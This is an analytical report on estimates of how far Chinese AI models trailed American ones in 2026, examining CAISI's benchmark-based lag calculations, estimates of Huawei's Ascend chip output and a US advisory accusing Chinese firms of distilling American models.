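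CAISI's wording varies between reports. In late 2025 it wrote that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking "was the most capable" Chinese model at its release, with no "probably", although it found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. For V4 Pro, it wrote that its evaluations "indicate" a lag of about eight months. For Kimi K3, it labelled its comparison preliminary and gave a wider error range, because the cyber score came from a single benchmark. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, quotes CAISI's September 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Without a key, readers can't tell whether "was", "indicate" and "probably" reflect different degrees of certainty or different writers.

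### British, congressional and Chinese accounts

PHIA's yardstick is for intelligence analysts. UK AISI, which tests AI models, instead gave its estimate in months, finding that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier in cyber capability by "4 to 7 months". The gap was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The two ends of the "4 to 7" month range come from different tests. On short, narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. The range therefore shows how the gap depends on the kind of work, not how uncertain the testers are about either number. The seven-month figure is the relevant one for a defender worried about long, unsupervised attacks. PHIA's analysts are supposed to state the source of their remaining doubt, and a similar sentence would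 have helped here.

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party were much firmer in November, when they dismissed the idea of a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. They relied partly on Anthropic's report that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. But five months is close to six, and other measurements show a larger gap. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored where the closed models had stood six to seven months before. The chairmen may be right about exploits in particular, but they made their claim about cybersecurity as a whole and did not hedge it.

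*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gives a Chinese view of the gap. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a research academy under China's industry ministry, told the newspaper that Chinese models are "broadly comparable" with leading foreign ones in basic capabilities and can be better at tasks in Chinese. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, put the gap at two to three months. These are individuals' remarks, not official assessments. The newspaper took its headline figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of an American company, which put the performance gap at about 3%, down from 15% early in the year.

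A gap in per cent can't be converted into months, and its size depends heavily on the choice of tests. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by four points on a set of graduate-level science questions, where both scored above 90, and by nineteen points on ExploitBench. An average of many easy tests would therefore show a much smaller gap than a selection of hard ones.

### The claims side by side

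| Document | Claim | Kind of capability | Likelihood word | Confidence level | Stated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2025 | China has a strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030 | Intention | almost certainly | None | None |
| Same | China's army plans to use language models for deception | Intention | probably | None | None |
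| Same | Chinese firms lead in image recognition and surveillance | Current products | None | None | None |
| U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026 | China is the most capable competitor | Overall ability | None | None | None |
| Same | China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Intention | None | None | None |
| Same, section on Asia | China will work to depend less on the US for AI | Intention | likely | None | None |
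| Department of War, 2025 | Chinese language models have narrowed the gap | Released models | None | None | None |
| Same | Commercial AI will help the army's cyber operations | Military use | probably | None | Examples of hackers using AI |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at release | Released model | probably (undefined) | None, but error margins on scores | Test results |
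| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 is 4 to 7 months behind in cyber | Released model | None | None | Test results |
| House Homeland Security Committee, 2026 | China is no longer safely six months behind in cyber | Released models | None | None | Tests by a company and NIST |

Nobody in the table gives a confidence level. The claims with the best evidence come from the two testing institutes.

### Why the wording is so bare

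The threat assessments are bare partly because they are short public summaries covering everything from fentanyl to the Arctic, and the agencies write them for members of Congress and the press as well as for specialists. In the foreword to the 2026 edition, the National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more information "in a classified setting". Confidence levels are particularly awkward to publish, because explaining why confidence is high may reveal, for instance, that the agencies have a source inside a Chinese laboratory.

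None of this explains why the agencies left out plain likelihood words. "Probably" takes up almost no space and reveals no source, and the same public document uses many such words on other subjects.

The agencies sometimes leave a confidence level out of the annual threat assessment. In January 2025 a CIA spokesperson told reporters that the agency judged, with low confidence, that COVID-19 was more likely to have a research-related origin than a natural one. Two months later the assessment repeated the CIA's judgment without the words "low confidence", so someone who read only the assessment could not tell how weak the CIA thought its evidence was. The agencies may also have left confidence levels out of the sentences on AI, or the analysts may never have rated them. The public text doesn't show which. It also doesn't show whether any agency disagreed, which a National Intelligence Estimate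 normally records.

The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish its evaluations of Chinese models, but the public record has gaps. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Department that CAISI was no longer publishing results on how Chinese models manipulate content, and July's report on GLM-5.2 has no section on the subject. He also described Chinese models as "potentially only 3-6 months behind" the American frontier. "Potentially" is on neither country's list of likelihood words, and a reader could easily miss the hedge because "only" follows it.

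## Measuring how far behind a released model is

Estimates of how far Chinese models trailed American ones in 2026 include Khanna's three to six months, CAISI's eight months and the Tsinghua professor's two to three months. They differ partly because they cover different models, and partly because they use different tests and different ways of converting scores into time. CAISI published its method with its result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so readers can follow the calculation from the test results to "about 8 months".

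### From test results to one score

In April 2026 CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It adapted item response theory, a method from exam research, to analyse the results. If enough students answer enough questions, the method can estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from the right and wrong answers. A plain average of the nine percentages would be hard to interpret, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and some models have not taken all of them.

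CAISI treated AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ (theta), each task has a difficulty δ (delta), and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, θ − δ is 0 and p is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the model's *odds* of success (the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing) by e, about 2.7, on every task. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, here from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. The method can also fill gaps in the results, which is how CAISI estimated V4 Pro's partly missing hacking score.

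CAISI gave the five domains equal weight, and gave equal weight to the benchmarks within each domain. Three of V4 Pro's nine benchmarks were in mathematics and one, ARC-AGI-2, was in abstract reasoning, so ARC-AGI-2 counted as much as the three maths tests combined. Equal weighting is reasonable, but an official who worries mainly about cyberattacks would choose different weights and get a different result.

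The formula also assumes that each model has a single level of ability, so a model that is excellent at maths and poor at hacking gets one number somewhere in between.

### What a gap of 460 points means

CAISI published the abilities on a scale like chess ratings, where 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1260 ± 28 (95% confidence intervals). The gap is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the error in the gap is √(28² + 28²), or about 40 points, which puts the odds ratio between roughly 11 and 18.

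The gap in success rates depends on how hard the task is. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 50% of the time, V4 Pro solves it about 7% of the time. When GPT-5.5's success rate is 90%, V4 Pro's is 39%, and when GPT-5.5's is 99%, V4 Pro's is 88%.

No individual benchmark result looks that lopsided. The table gives the percentage scores CAISI published in May and July for GPT-5.5, V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The last column is GPT-5.5's odds on each benchmark divided by V4 Pro's.

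| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Odds ratio, GPT-5.5 to V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 70.5 | 32 (partly estimated) | 39.3 | 5.1 |
| Cyber | ExploitBench | 40.7 | no score | 21.4 | – |
| Software | PortBench | 78.0 | 43.8 | 41.7 | 4.5 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81.0 | 73.6 | 75.3 | 1.5 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79.0 | 73.5 | 74.5 | 1.4 |
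| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 95.5 | 90.4 | 91.4 | 2.3 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 46 | no score | 4.4 |
| Maths | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 98.6 | – |
| Maths | PUMaC 2024 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 95.5 | 1.0 |
| Maths | SMT 2025 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 3.4 |

The largest odds ratio is about 5, but the overall figure of 14 can still be right because it applies to a single task, while a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Both models nearly always solve 40 of them, neither ever solves another 20, and GPT-5.5 solves each of the remaining 40 half the time, so it scores 60%. With odds 14 times lower on those last 40, V4 Pro solves about 3 of them and scores 43%. The odds ratio between the two scores is only 2, even though it is 14 on every task where the models differ.

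### From points to months

CAISI did not always give a lag in months. Its September 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and NIST described the gap by the number of tasks solved. CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking gave no lag either, and the scores would have made one hard to choose. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0, the same as DeepSeek V3.1 and far below GPT-5's 73.5. On a maths contest it scored 93.1, about a point higher than GPT-5, which was three months old.

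A single ability score removes that difficulty but averages over such differences. On that score, V4 Pro matched the eight-month-old GPT-5.

CAISI also drew a trend line for each country through its frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. The lag is the horizontal distance from a point on the Chinese line back to the American line at the same height. CAISI read it as roughly eight months. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, a set of notes on CAISI's chart, puts it at six to nine months and finds that the two lines rise at about the same rate, so the chart doesn't show China catching up.

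If GPT-5 stood near 800 and GPT-5.5 reached 1260 about eight months later, the American frontier rose by about 58 points a month, and CAISI's error margin of ± 28 points equals about half a month of progress either way. Progress was uneven, though. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 in February 2026, which would suggest only about 33 points a month up to then. Even at that pace, 28 points is less than a month of progress.

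The choice of tests has a much larger effect. By CAISI's reading, the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's benchmarks put it eight months behind. This six-month difference is about twelve times the error margin.

CAISI says V4 Pro fell behind on three benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. These have the three highest odds ratios in the table. CAISI describes PortBench and its version of ARC-AGI-2 as *held-out*, meaning that their questions have not been published and models can't have trained on them. CAISI's older results also suggest that V4 Pro's overall result depends heavily on these three. In December CAISI listed GPT-5's scores on four public benchmarks, and V4 Pro later beat all of them, scoring 74 to GPT-5's 63 on SWE-Bench Verified, 90 to 87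 on GPQA, 97 to 92 on OTIS-AIME and 96 to 92 on SMT. CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations. If it didn't, V4 Pro ended up level with GPT-5 overall only because it did worse on other tests.

A confidence interval of ± 28 points therefore covers only the smaller part of the uncertainty. It shows how precisely the results measure a model's ability, given the benchmarks, weights and formula used. In a separate statistical paper that analysed 22 models on three benchmarks, CAISI estimated "generalized accuracy", its term for roughly how a model would do on further tasks of the same kind. This is an improvement, but officials still can't use it to estimate how the lag would change with tasks of a different kind.

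The two-month figure is probably the less reliable end of the range. SPAR Research (2026) compared 194 pairs of scores and found that laboratories' own figures were on average 5 points higher than independent ones. This difference did not vary significantly between American and Chinese laboratories. It also found that the measured gap between the two countries varies almost fivefold depending on the metric, so there is no strong reason to treat the eight-month figure as exact either.

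### How 3% and eight months can both be right

The 3% gap that China Daily took from Bloomberg Intelligence is part of a series. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the twelve months before it fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. The 3% may not contradict CAISI's eight months, though a reader could easily think one of them must be wrong.

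They can both be right because a percentage point counts for much more near 100% than near 50%. A model that solves 99% of tasks has odds of 99 to 1, about four times the 24 to 1 odds of a model that solves 96%. If the tasks were all equally hard, that gap would be about 246 points on CAISI's scale, or more than four months at 58 points a month. The gap between 50% and 53% would be about 21 points, or eleven days.

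In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 scored 98.7% on SMT 2025 and V4 Pro scored 95.7%. The benchmark has only 58 problems, so the models differ by fewer than two. Because both solved almost every problem, SMT 2025 is a poor guide to the size of the gap in capability.

A percentage gap can also shrink when the weaker model isn't catching up. Suppose GPT-5.5 has 14 times V4 Pro's odds of success on every task. On a test where GPT-5.5 scores 90%, V4 Pro scores 39% and trails by 51 points. On a much easier test, where GPT-5.5 scores 99.9%, V4 Pro scores 98.6% and trails by about one point. If both countries' models improve at the same rate and the test stays the same, the percentage gap narrows every year. The fall in Bloomberg Intelligence's figure from 15% to 3% may still reflect real progress, since strong Chinese models came out over those months, but the percentage alone isn't enough to tell how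 much.

Percentages of CAISI's ability scores would be even worse. V4 Pro's score of 800 is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1260, but the gap would be 20% if CAISI added 1,000 to every model's score and every task's difficulty. This wouldn't change any predictions, because the formula uses only the difference between a model's score and a task's difficulty.

### GLM-5.2 and a changed set of tests

GLM-5.2 was released about six months (187 days) after GPT-5.2, the American model it matched overall, and about four months after the one it matched in cyber. CAISI fitted a separate statistical model for cyber.

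There is only weak evidence that China's best open-weight models cut the lag from eight months to six in about two months. CAISI's July report added ExploitBench and has no abstract reasoning domain, so ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest results against GPT-5.5, no longer counts. GLM-5.2 also scored much like V4 Pro on most of the benchmarks they share, so it is odd that the two should match American models released four months apart.

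One possible explanation is that the American frontier hardly moved in late 2025. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from dozens of benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored a little over 152 in December. When the frontier moves that slowly, a Chinese model that improves by two points appears to gain four months. When the frontier jumps, even a large difference in ability changes the measured lag only slightly.

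This probably also explains why Epoch AI and CAISI gave such different time lags for similar capability gaps. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points since January, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI's comparison covered the same gap, since it found V4 Pro level with GPT-5 and compared it with GPT-5.5. Epoch AI estimated a lag of four months, and CAISI estimated eight.

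CAISI's trend lines smooth out such flat stretches. In the July report, CAISI fitted them to frontier models from OpenAI's o1 onwards, when leading models began to work through problems step by step before answering. It also shaded the region where the true line plausibly lies. It could have converted that region into a range of months for how far behind the model is, which would have been more useful to officials than the margins on the individual scores.

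### Other counts of the lag

Epoch AI's best-known figure, published in January 2026, is that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of fourteen. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, his April testimony to a House committee on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) said that China's capabilities "are generally considered to be about seven months" behind, citing Epoch AI in a footnote. He presented the three-year average as the current gap and left out the range.

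Mahmood also argued that Chinese models stay consistently a few months behind because their makers distil American ones, and that independent work would be unlikely to produce such a regular lag. Distillation may well contribute, but the lag has not been very regular, varying between four and fourteen months. It would also stay fairly constant if the two countries' models improved at similar rates.

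Some other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones instead of Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap because most leading open-weight models are now Chinese. Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at three months in October 2025, before its four-month estimate the following May. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

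The most recent count, from 3 December, is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that keeps one scale over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high and the release of the open model's weights. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, was 130 days behind at release, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro, now the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had replaced it in the 29 days since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

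A lag is smallest on the day of a release and grows by a day every day until the next one. An estimate made at release will be lower than an average over the year, even if both use the same tests. The estimate also depends on which release date is used. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to NIST, and published the weights only afterwards.

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
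| Epoch AI | January 2026 | Chinese with American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | May 2026 | V4 Pro with American models | about 2 months |
| CAISI, on its own benchmarks | May 2026 | V4 Pro with American models | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, calculated from release dates | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | about 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
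| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Chinese open-weight with American models | 4 months |
| Barry | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |

CAISI's later reports on Chinese models dealt with the cyber skills of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so its last overall result is from July. All the figures in the table are for released models. An official who wants a single estimate for late 2026 could reasonably give a lag of about three to seven months and add that the low end comes from a broad public index and the high end from cyber tests.

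A Chinese model that stays six months behind the American frontier falls further behind in ability if the frontier speeds up. Epoch AI's index had been rising by about 15 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. That is 24 points above GPT-5's score fifteen months earlier, a rise of about 19 points a year.

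### Objections to the examiner

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation to declare that American AI dominates. In a Hacker News discussion, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter took the V4 Pro results as a sign that DeepSeek had tuned the model for public benchmarks. He added that a less charitable reader could say American models do best on tests only the American government can run, and that a Chinese-led evaluation might well reach the opposite conclusion.

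The complaint that CAISI uses its own unpublished tests is literally true of only one of the nine benchmarks, PortBench. ARC-AGI-2 belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, and CTF-Archive-Diamond, though CAISI built it, is public and uses puzzles from an Arizona State University platform. Keeping questions private prevents developers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the test. CAISI could help by publishing the fuller description of PortBench that it promised in May, along with a few retired tasks.

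CAISI's main answer to the charge of bias is that it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. This addresses the most serious suspicion, that CAISI ran many tests and reported only those on which DeepSeek did badly. It doesn't show that the set fairly represents what AI can do, and CAISI changed the set between May and July. The change was probably innocent, but the commitment would be easier to verify if CAISI published a dated list of benchmarks and weights before testing.

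UK AISI and Epoch AI's own tests also point to a lag, with both groups putting recent Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. One is a British government body and the other an American research group, so their results don't fully answer the objection, but neither reports to the Commerce Department.

A more technical objection concerns *scaffolding*, the software around a model that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. CAISI used the same simple scaffold for all models on most of its agent tests. It also capped them at a million "weighted tokens" per task on PortBench and the hacking puzzles, and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified. Tokens are units of text, and those a model writes count in full towards the cap, while those it reads count for much less. These equal conditions are fair in one sense, but a developer may have trained its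 model to work with a different scaffold, and a token cap ignores price. V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the small American model GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, so a cap in dollars would probably have given it more attempts than the top American models. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of such settings.

Even a short instruction can change a model's score. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt from Z.ai that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a statement of its confidence. On SMT 2025, a fall from 97.8% to 91.8% would cut the odds of success to about a quarter of their original value.

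CAISI tried to prevent such mistakes. It used Z.ai's prompt and the developers' recommended settings, and it ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. It also reproduced the developers' published scores on GPQA-Diamond for both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and on a maths contest for GLM-5.2, which is good evidence that the models were running properly. However, both are question-and-answer tests, so they provide little evidence about the scaffold, and two of the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did much worse than GPT-5.5 are agent tests.

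CAISI also switched off the outer safeguards of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview for its July capability tests, so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but the public can't use those versions. A laboratory in Beijing that wanted to repeat the comparison could download GLM-5.2 but couldn't get the American models in the same form.

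## Estimating what cannot be tested

CAISI could measure GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had published its weights. Outsiders can't do that with a model a company keeps on its own servers. Benchmarks also don't show how many AI chips Huawei makes, how much Chinese models derive from American ones, or what the Chinese army can do with AI. Officials still ask about these things, and analysts have to answer from indirect evidence.

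### Models a rival has not released

Most developers are already training their next model when they release the current one, so DeepSeek almost certainly has something better in-house than its latest release. Judging how much better is harder. Company filings can show what a firm spends on computing, and research papers show what its staff worked on. But private companies file little, and papers come out late and contain only what the company chose to publish. An engineer or an intercepted message might provide direct evidence, though the engineer may be repeating a colleague's boast and the message may describe an earlier training run.

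Analysts can use photographs of data centres and records of their power supply to estimate the maximum number of chips a company could be running. This estimate is less useful in China, where companies are shorter of chips than of electricity, so a large, well-powered data centre may be half empty. "China has no power constraints, just silicon constraints", the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote, in a line the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) quoted to the Commerce Secretary that December.

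This shortage of chips is the best reason to doubt that a Chinese laboratory is hiding a model far ahead of everyone else's. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Chinese AI companies routinely admit to the shortage. They might exaggerate it in the hope of buying more American chips, but independent estimates of China's chip output also indicate a shortage. This doesn't rule out such a model, because US export controls allow Chinese companies to rent American chips through cloud services, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

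A company's silence is hard to interpret too. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. An outsider who saw no R2 for months could easily have concluded that DeepSeek was holding back a strong model.

Using only open evidence, an analyst could judge it unlikely that China's best private model outperforms America's best private model, with moderate confidence at most. The analyst should have low confidence in any figure for the gap between a company's private and public models.

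### How many chips Huawei made in 2025

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells them under the name Ascend. The US government's published figure for Ascend chips in 2025 was about a quarter of what later evidence showed, even though chips should be easier to count than secret models, because factories make them and customers buy them.

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's production capacity for Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000". Zafar, in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, reports no likelihood or confidence level for this estimate. Kessler did warn members against a "false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).

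Higher estimates already existed. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reported that an analyst at the bank Mizuho had forecast 700,000 shipments. In September, the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put the figure at 805,000 and called 200,000 "significantly off the mark". The following April, Reuters saw data from the market research firm IDC showing that Huawei had shipped about 812,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026).

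| Source | Date | Ascend chips in 2025 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizuho | May 2025 | 700,000 | Shipments of three Ascend models |
| Kessler | June 2025 | at most 200,000 | Production capacity |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | Planned production |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | Shipments, including chips with foreign-made parts |
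| IDC | April 2026 | 812,000 | Shipments |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | Production |

The last three figures agree closely, but they may not be fully independent. Epoch AI, for instance, takes its forecasts of Chinese memory production from SemiAnalysis.

Kessler may have been counting something narrower. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip that year, combines two logic dies, which do the calculations, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed them data. Huawei got many of these parts from abroad. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in Taiwan, in breach of export controls. The Pentagon had reported about two million. They also estimate that Samsung sent seven million memory stacks to China in the month between the announcement of new controls and their enforcement. In October 2025, TechInsights found TSMC dies and South Korean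 memory in the 910C.

If Kessler meant chips China could make entirely at home, 200,000 might even have been too high, because Chinese factories made very little of this memory in 2025. But the lawmakers wanted to know whether China was gaining ground, and a stockpiled foreign part is as useful in a data centre as a domestic one. Kessler could have prevented the confusion by adding "not counting chips made with foreign parts".

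### Why the estimates differ so much

Analysts who work from the factory side multiply several uncertain numbers:

good dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

910C chips = the smaller of (good dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ 8)

A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory prints dies, and the yield is the share of dies that work. A 910C die measures about 665 square millimetres, so roughly 80 fit on a standard wafer. If Mizuho's estimate of a 30% yield applies to the dies, 24 of them work, enough for 12 chips at two dies each. Making 200,000 chips would then take about 16,700 wafers a year, or 1,400 a month. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's dies, would have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. So 200,000 chips would use about 3% of that capacity, and 800,000 would use about 12%. Analysts can't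 tell from a satellite photograph of the factory whether the share is 3% or 12%, and SMIC has good reason to keep it secret.

The yield matters as much. The same wafers would produce twice as many chips at a yield of 60% as at 30%. Of the 805,000 chips in the SemiAnalysis estimate, 653,000 were 910Cs, which have two dies each. If the rest had one die each, the total comes to nearly 1.5 million dies, so a reader who confused dies with chips could also overestimate Huawei's output by almost a factor of two.

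Even careful writers can misreport public estimates. In December 2025 McGuire, a former official now at CFR, called 800,000 chips a "very aggressive" assumption and double the highest public estimate, although Mizuho had published an estimate of 700,000 and SemiAnalysis one of 805,000. McGuire gave SemiAnalysis's figure for 2025 as 200,000 to 300,000. The September report does forecast about 300,000, but for 2026 and assuming Huawei would have only Chinese memory, so McGuire may have put it in the wrong year. The error barely affected the main argument, because even 800,000 chips would have only about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's output.

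### The official figure for 2026

Six months after Kessler's testimony, the official view had reversed. According to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, US officials concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* repeated an unconfirmed Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds in 2026, including about 430,000 910Cs.

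If the press reports are accurate, officials' estimates were far too low for 2025 and far too high for 2026. Each error favored the argument of the people using the estimate. The low figure reassured lawmakers who feared that export controls were failing. The high one supported President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. He made that decision after concluding that Huawei already offered comparable systems, according to Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). That doesn't prove anyone distorted the numbers, and Kessler's warning is some evidence that he did not. But neither the Commerce Department nor the White House has to follow ICD 203, which would have required them to explain so large a change. The select committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, requested a briefing on the evidence.

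A broader judgment can still deserve high confidence. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to match the computing power of 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, and Nvidia's output to match 23 million. That puts Huawei under 4% of Nvidia's total, or at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals. Feith cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that Huawei would produce 1% to 2% as much as the United States. Analysts can disagree about the number of chips by a factor of two or three and still be sure that Huawei makes a small fraction of what Nvidia does.

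China's total stock of chips is harder to estimate than Huawei's output, because Huawei supplied only about a fifth of the four million AI accelerators that IDC counted in China in 2025. Customs records miss smuggled chips, and court cases reveal only the smugglers who were caught. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, according to Rep. Amo's office. Legal sales can also be hard to count. Kessler confirmed in July 2026 that Chinese firms had bought H200s but gave no number, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank.

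### The distillation advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory, the US government's fullest case that Chinese companies copy American models. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly disguised their requests by spreading them across shared subscriptions, cloud providers and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations".

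Similar accusations predated the advisory. Just Security notes that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. Mahmood told Congress about a memo OpenAI had sent on the subject in February 2026. In April the White House warned in a memo that distillation lets foreign companies cheaply release models that "appear to match" American ones, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The advisory added lists of the models each company had allegedly queried.

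The agencies state the extraction itself as fact. The evidence is strongest here, because American companies keep records of requests to their models and the lists probably come from those records. But intermediaries mix many customers' traffic, which makes it hard to tell who sent a request, and the American companies compete with the firms they accuse.

Some details are also inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but Sonnet 4.5 would still have come out after the period they give. Moonshot's list includes OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so access to it wasn't restricted. These mistakes don't refute the charge, but they suggest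 that nobody checked the lists closely against release dates.

The agencies are just as firm that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development rather than a supplement. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the amount a company takes is weak evidence of how much its models depend on distillation. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even ten billion distilled tokens would be less than a thousandth of that. But developers tend to use distilled material late in training, when a small amount of good reasoning or coding data can improve a model a great deal. The direct test would be to train the same model with and without the American data, which only the Chinese companies could do. Outsiders could get a useful indication by watching whether Chinese progress slows after American companies block the traffic.

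The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and later "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". If they meant "likely" as ICD 203 defines it, they thought there was a 55–80% chance that Beijing knew. They give no reason for this estimate in either sentence. As The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out, they allege that Beijing was aware of the companies' actions, not that it directed them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the charge as tacit encouragement, which goes further than awareness.

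Officials spoke more loosely. On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the Chinese that "they can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. "Never" implies a probability of zero, for which ICD 203 has no term. A company that distils a model could also overtake the model's maker, either by adding its own training or because the maker slows down.

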